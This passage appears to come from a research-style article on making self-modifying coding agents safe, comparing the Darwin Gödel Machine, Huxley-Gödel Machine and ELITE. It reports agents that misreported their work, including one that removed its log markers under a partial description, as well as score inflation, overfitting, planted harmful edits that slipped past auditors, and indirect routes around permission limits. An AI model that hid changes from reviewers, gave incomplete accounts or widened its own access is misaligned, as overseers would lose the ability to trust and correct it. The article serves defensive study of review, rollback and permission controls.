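| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

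ELITE nearly matched the other two on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, even though they had used those tasks in their search, and it beat them on the remaining two benchmarks. The percentages fit test sets of 50 tasks, so its lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified is about four tasks. ELITE also improved an established harness, mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

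This fits poorly with the first view, that improvement comes from testing each version on tasks. A likely explanation is that current models can already supply much of what a good coding agent needs. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points.

Reading the code can reveal strengths and faults that a benchmark score doesn't show. In one round, one version reported failed commands but timed out on long output, while another read all the output but did not report failures. The combined version reported failures and read all the output. In another case, a proposed editing tool accepted approximate matches, so if asked to change a setting called "timeout_s", which did not exist, it would have changed "timeout_ms" instead. The combined version left out approximate matching.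 A benchmark could easily miss this fault if none of its tasks involved such similar names.

Without a score in the loop, the agent has no score to inflate, no test answers to copy and no reward for overfitting. But the loop can't detect updates that make the agent worse. Two of the five accepted updates in the run lowered the score, and the system kept both. One of the seven versions in the first successful round solved only 3.3% of tasks, and the fixed checks did not flag it. Over the whole run, those checks rejected seven versions, six because of false alarms from a type check and one for changing a file outside its limits.

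Without the checks, the average score over the three benchmarks was 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%, so the checks need the same protection from editing as a scoring script. But they would let through a harmful habit that doesn't stop the program from working, such as skipping a security check on web connections. The only other defence is the model's own judgment, which isn't always good. Models that rewrote expert-written skills without feedback made them worse by deleting useful instructions. ELITE may have done better because it added missing features instead.

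### What a human reviewer can see

A person who reads a code change can see which files it touches, which checks it removes and whether it opens a new network connection. Unlike a fixed check, a person can also notice that a change serves the wrong purpose or that a rule is missing. A reviewer would not need much expertise to object to a line that sets the accuracy to 1.0.

It is much harder to predict how the model will respond to an edit. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a 68-line addition to the prompt fixed a database-recovery task, although the addition did not mention that task and the agent had not predicted the fix. A reviewer can read every word of such an edit without knowing which tasks it will affect. The description attached to a change can also mislead. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its log markers described the edit as a move to structured records, which was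 true but left out the important part.

Summaries of an agent's work have the same weakness. *From prompt rules to failing tests*, an undated post by a software developer, describes tests in which sessions that broke architectural rules still passed every functional test and produced clean summaries. The same instructions worked well on a current model but failed almost every time on the previous generation. An approved edit may therefore need another review when the base model changes, even if the edit's text stays the same.

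The number of edits also makes human review difficult. ELITE attempted about 16 self-modifications per hour. If a careful review took 15 minutes, reviewing every attempt would take about four hours for each hour of search. Reviewing only the versions that pass the checks is more realistic, since there were five in ten rounds, but each combined several changes and would take longer to review.

With GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, people review what the software is supposed to do before the agent writes it. A prover then checks the code, and tests cover what can't be proved. Osmani's *Agentic Verification* (2026) similarly describes people reviewing evidence as well as code changes. This seems a sensible use of limited attention, but neither source measures how many bad changes reviewers catch this way. The evidence also has to come from somewhere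 the agent can't edit, or the reviewer will be approving the agent's own account.

Builders can reduce the human review load by sorting edits by the harm they could do. Edits to a file viewer can go through automatic checks, with people reading a random sample. A person should read every edit that affects scoring, logs, memory of past approvals or the code that starts other agents. Model auditors can help with the sorting, but the best one in the harness-tampering study missed about 13% of planted bad edits.

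### Undoing an edit

Rollback reduces the harm from mistakes in review, especially when each change is a separate commit. Lin and colleagues also keep the agent's long-term memory in the same version history as its code, so the system can restore both. If memory is stored elsewhere, restoring the old code may not remove the bad lesson saved with the edit.

Undoing an old edit can cause problems if later edits depend on it. Suppose the third edit adds a new test runner and the seventh deletes the old one. Undoing only the third leaves the agent with no test runner. It is safer to restore a complete earlier version, check it under the current rules and then reapply the later edits worth keeping.

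Restoring a harness does not reverse permanent effects, such as a leaked password or a deleted customer database. Rollback is therefore a poor safeguard for changes that let the agent act outside a sandbox, though it is a good one when the effects stay inside.

### Why permissions should not widen

An agent's permissions limit the damage from every mistake that review misses. Under Shah and Kathrotia's rule that no child may have wider permissions than its parent,

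Pₜ ⊆ P₀,

where Pₜ is the set of actions open to version t. However many edits follow, no version can do anything that the original agent was not allowed to do. People can examine P₀ once, carefully, instead of judging a stream of small requests. Suppose they wrongly approved just 1% of requests for wider access. After 80 requests, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 55%.

Small requests can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can both read a password file and use the network can send the passwords to someone else, while either permission alone allows only limited harm. This matters for systems that combine code from different lineages. If one parent can read the file and the other can use the network, the child should get neither permission, because it should inherit only those that both parents have.

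Software can enforce the rule. In *L3M* (2026), an agent adds a tool by writing a program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the new tool can access only what the agent could already access. The system checks the program's form before compiling it, because compiling can itself run code. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) discusses similar methods for permission changes in NVIDIA's OpenShell project. A solver can look for any action that the new policy allows and the old one forbids. If none exists, the change hasn't widened access.

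The limit does not stop an agent from misusing access it already has, so P₀ should be as small as the work allows. The limit also blocks some useful edits, such as adding a tool that looks up current documentation online. If the agent needs wider access, a person outside the loop should grant it and treat the result as a new starting agent.

### What would justify relying on each safeguard

| Safeguard | Cost | What it can catch | Main blind spot |
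|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions with rollback | A benchmark run every round | Edits that don't produce their predicted fixes | Harm that no task measures |
| Proof of a rule | Writing the rule and building a sound verifier | Every breach of that rule | Anything the rule leaves out |
| Fixed validity checks | Low | Code that doesn't run or breaks set limits | Working code that is worse or unsafe |
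| Model audit | About 0.4 to 14 cents per change | 75% to 87% of planted bad edits, depending on the model | Unfamiliar breaches |
| Human review | Skilled time for every change | Wrong purposes and missing rules | Effects on the model's behaviour, and details in long changes |
| Permission limit | Some useful edits lost | Any increase in access | Misuse of existing access |

To measure how much the predictions help, researchers would need to run the same loop with and without them on an equal budget. Lin and colleagues' comparisons don't show this because they only swap parts of the finished harness in and out. Testing the saved versions for security and refusals would show whether the method also prevents damage that the benchmark doesn't measure.

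A set of proved rules is trustworthy if it would have rejected most of the recorded harmful edits, and if people who try to get bad programs past the verifier fail. The next step for ext is to repeat the comparison many times on varied tasks.

Evaluation-free improvement needs to be tested over much longer runs, because five accepted updates are too few to show how often the agent gets worse or whether the losses build up. Other self-editing systems also lack a long study.

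Builders can test human reviewers and model auditors by planting harmful edits among ordinary ones, with as many edits to check as they would have in practice. If a reviewer catches all of 59 varied examples, builders can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 5% of edits of that kind. People and auditors should judge the same edits to show whether they miss the same ones, since a second check adds little if they do. Builders should also count false alarms, because reviewers who see too many may start approving everything.

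Permission limits require the least evidence about the edits, because they work even when every other check is wrong about an edit. Their enforcement needs testing, including against indirect ways around the limits, such as the agent asking another program with wider access to do the work.
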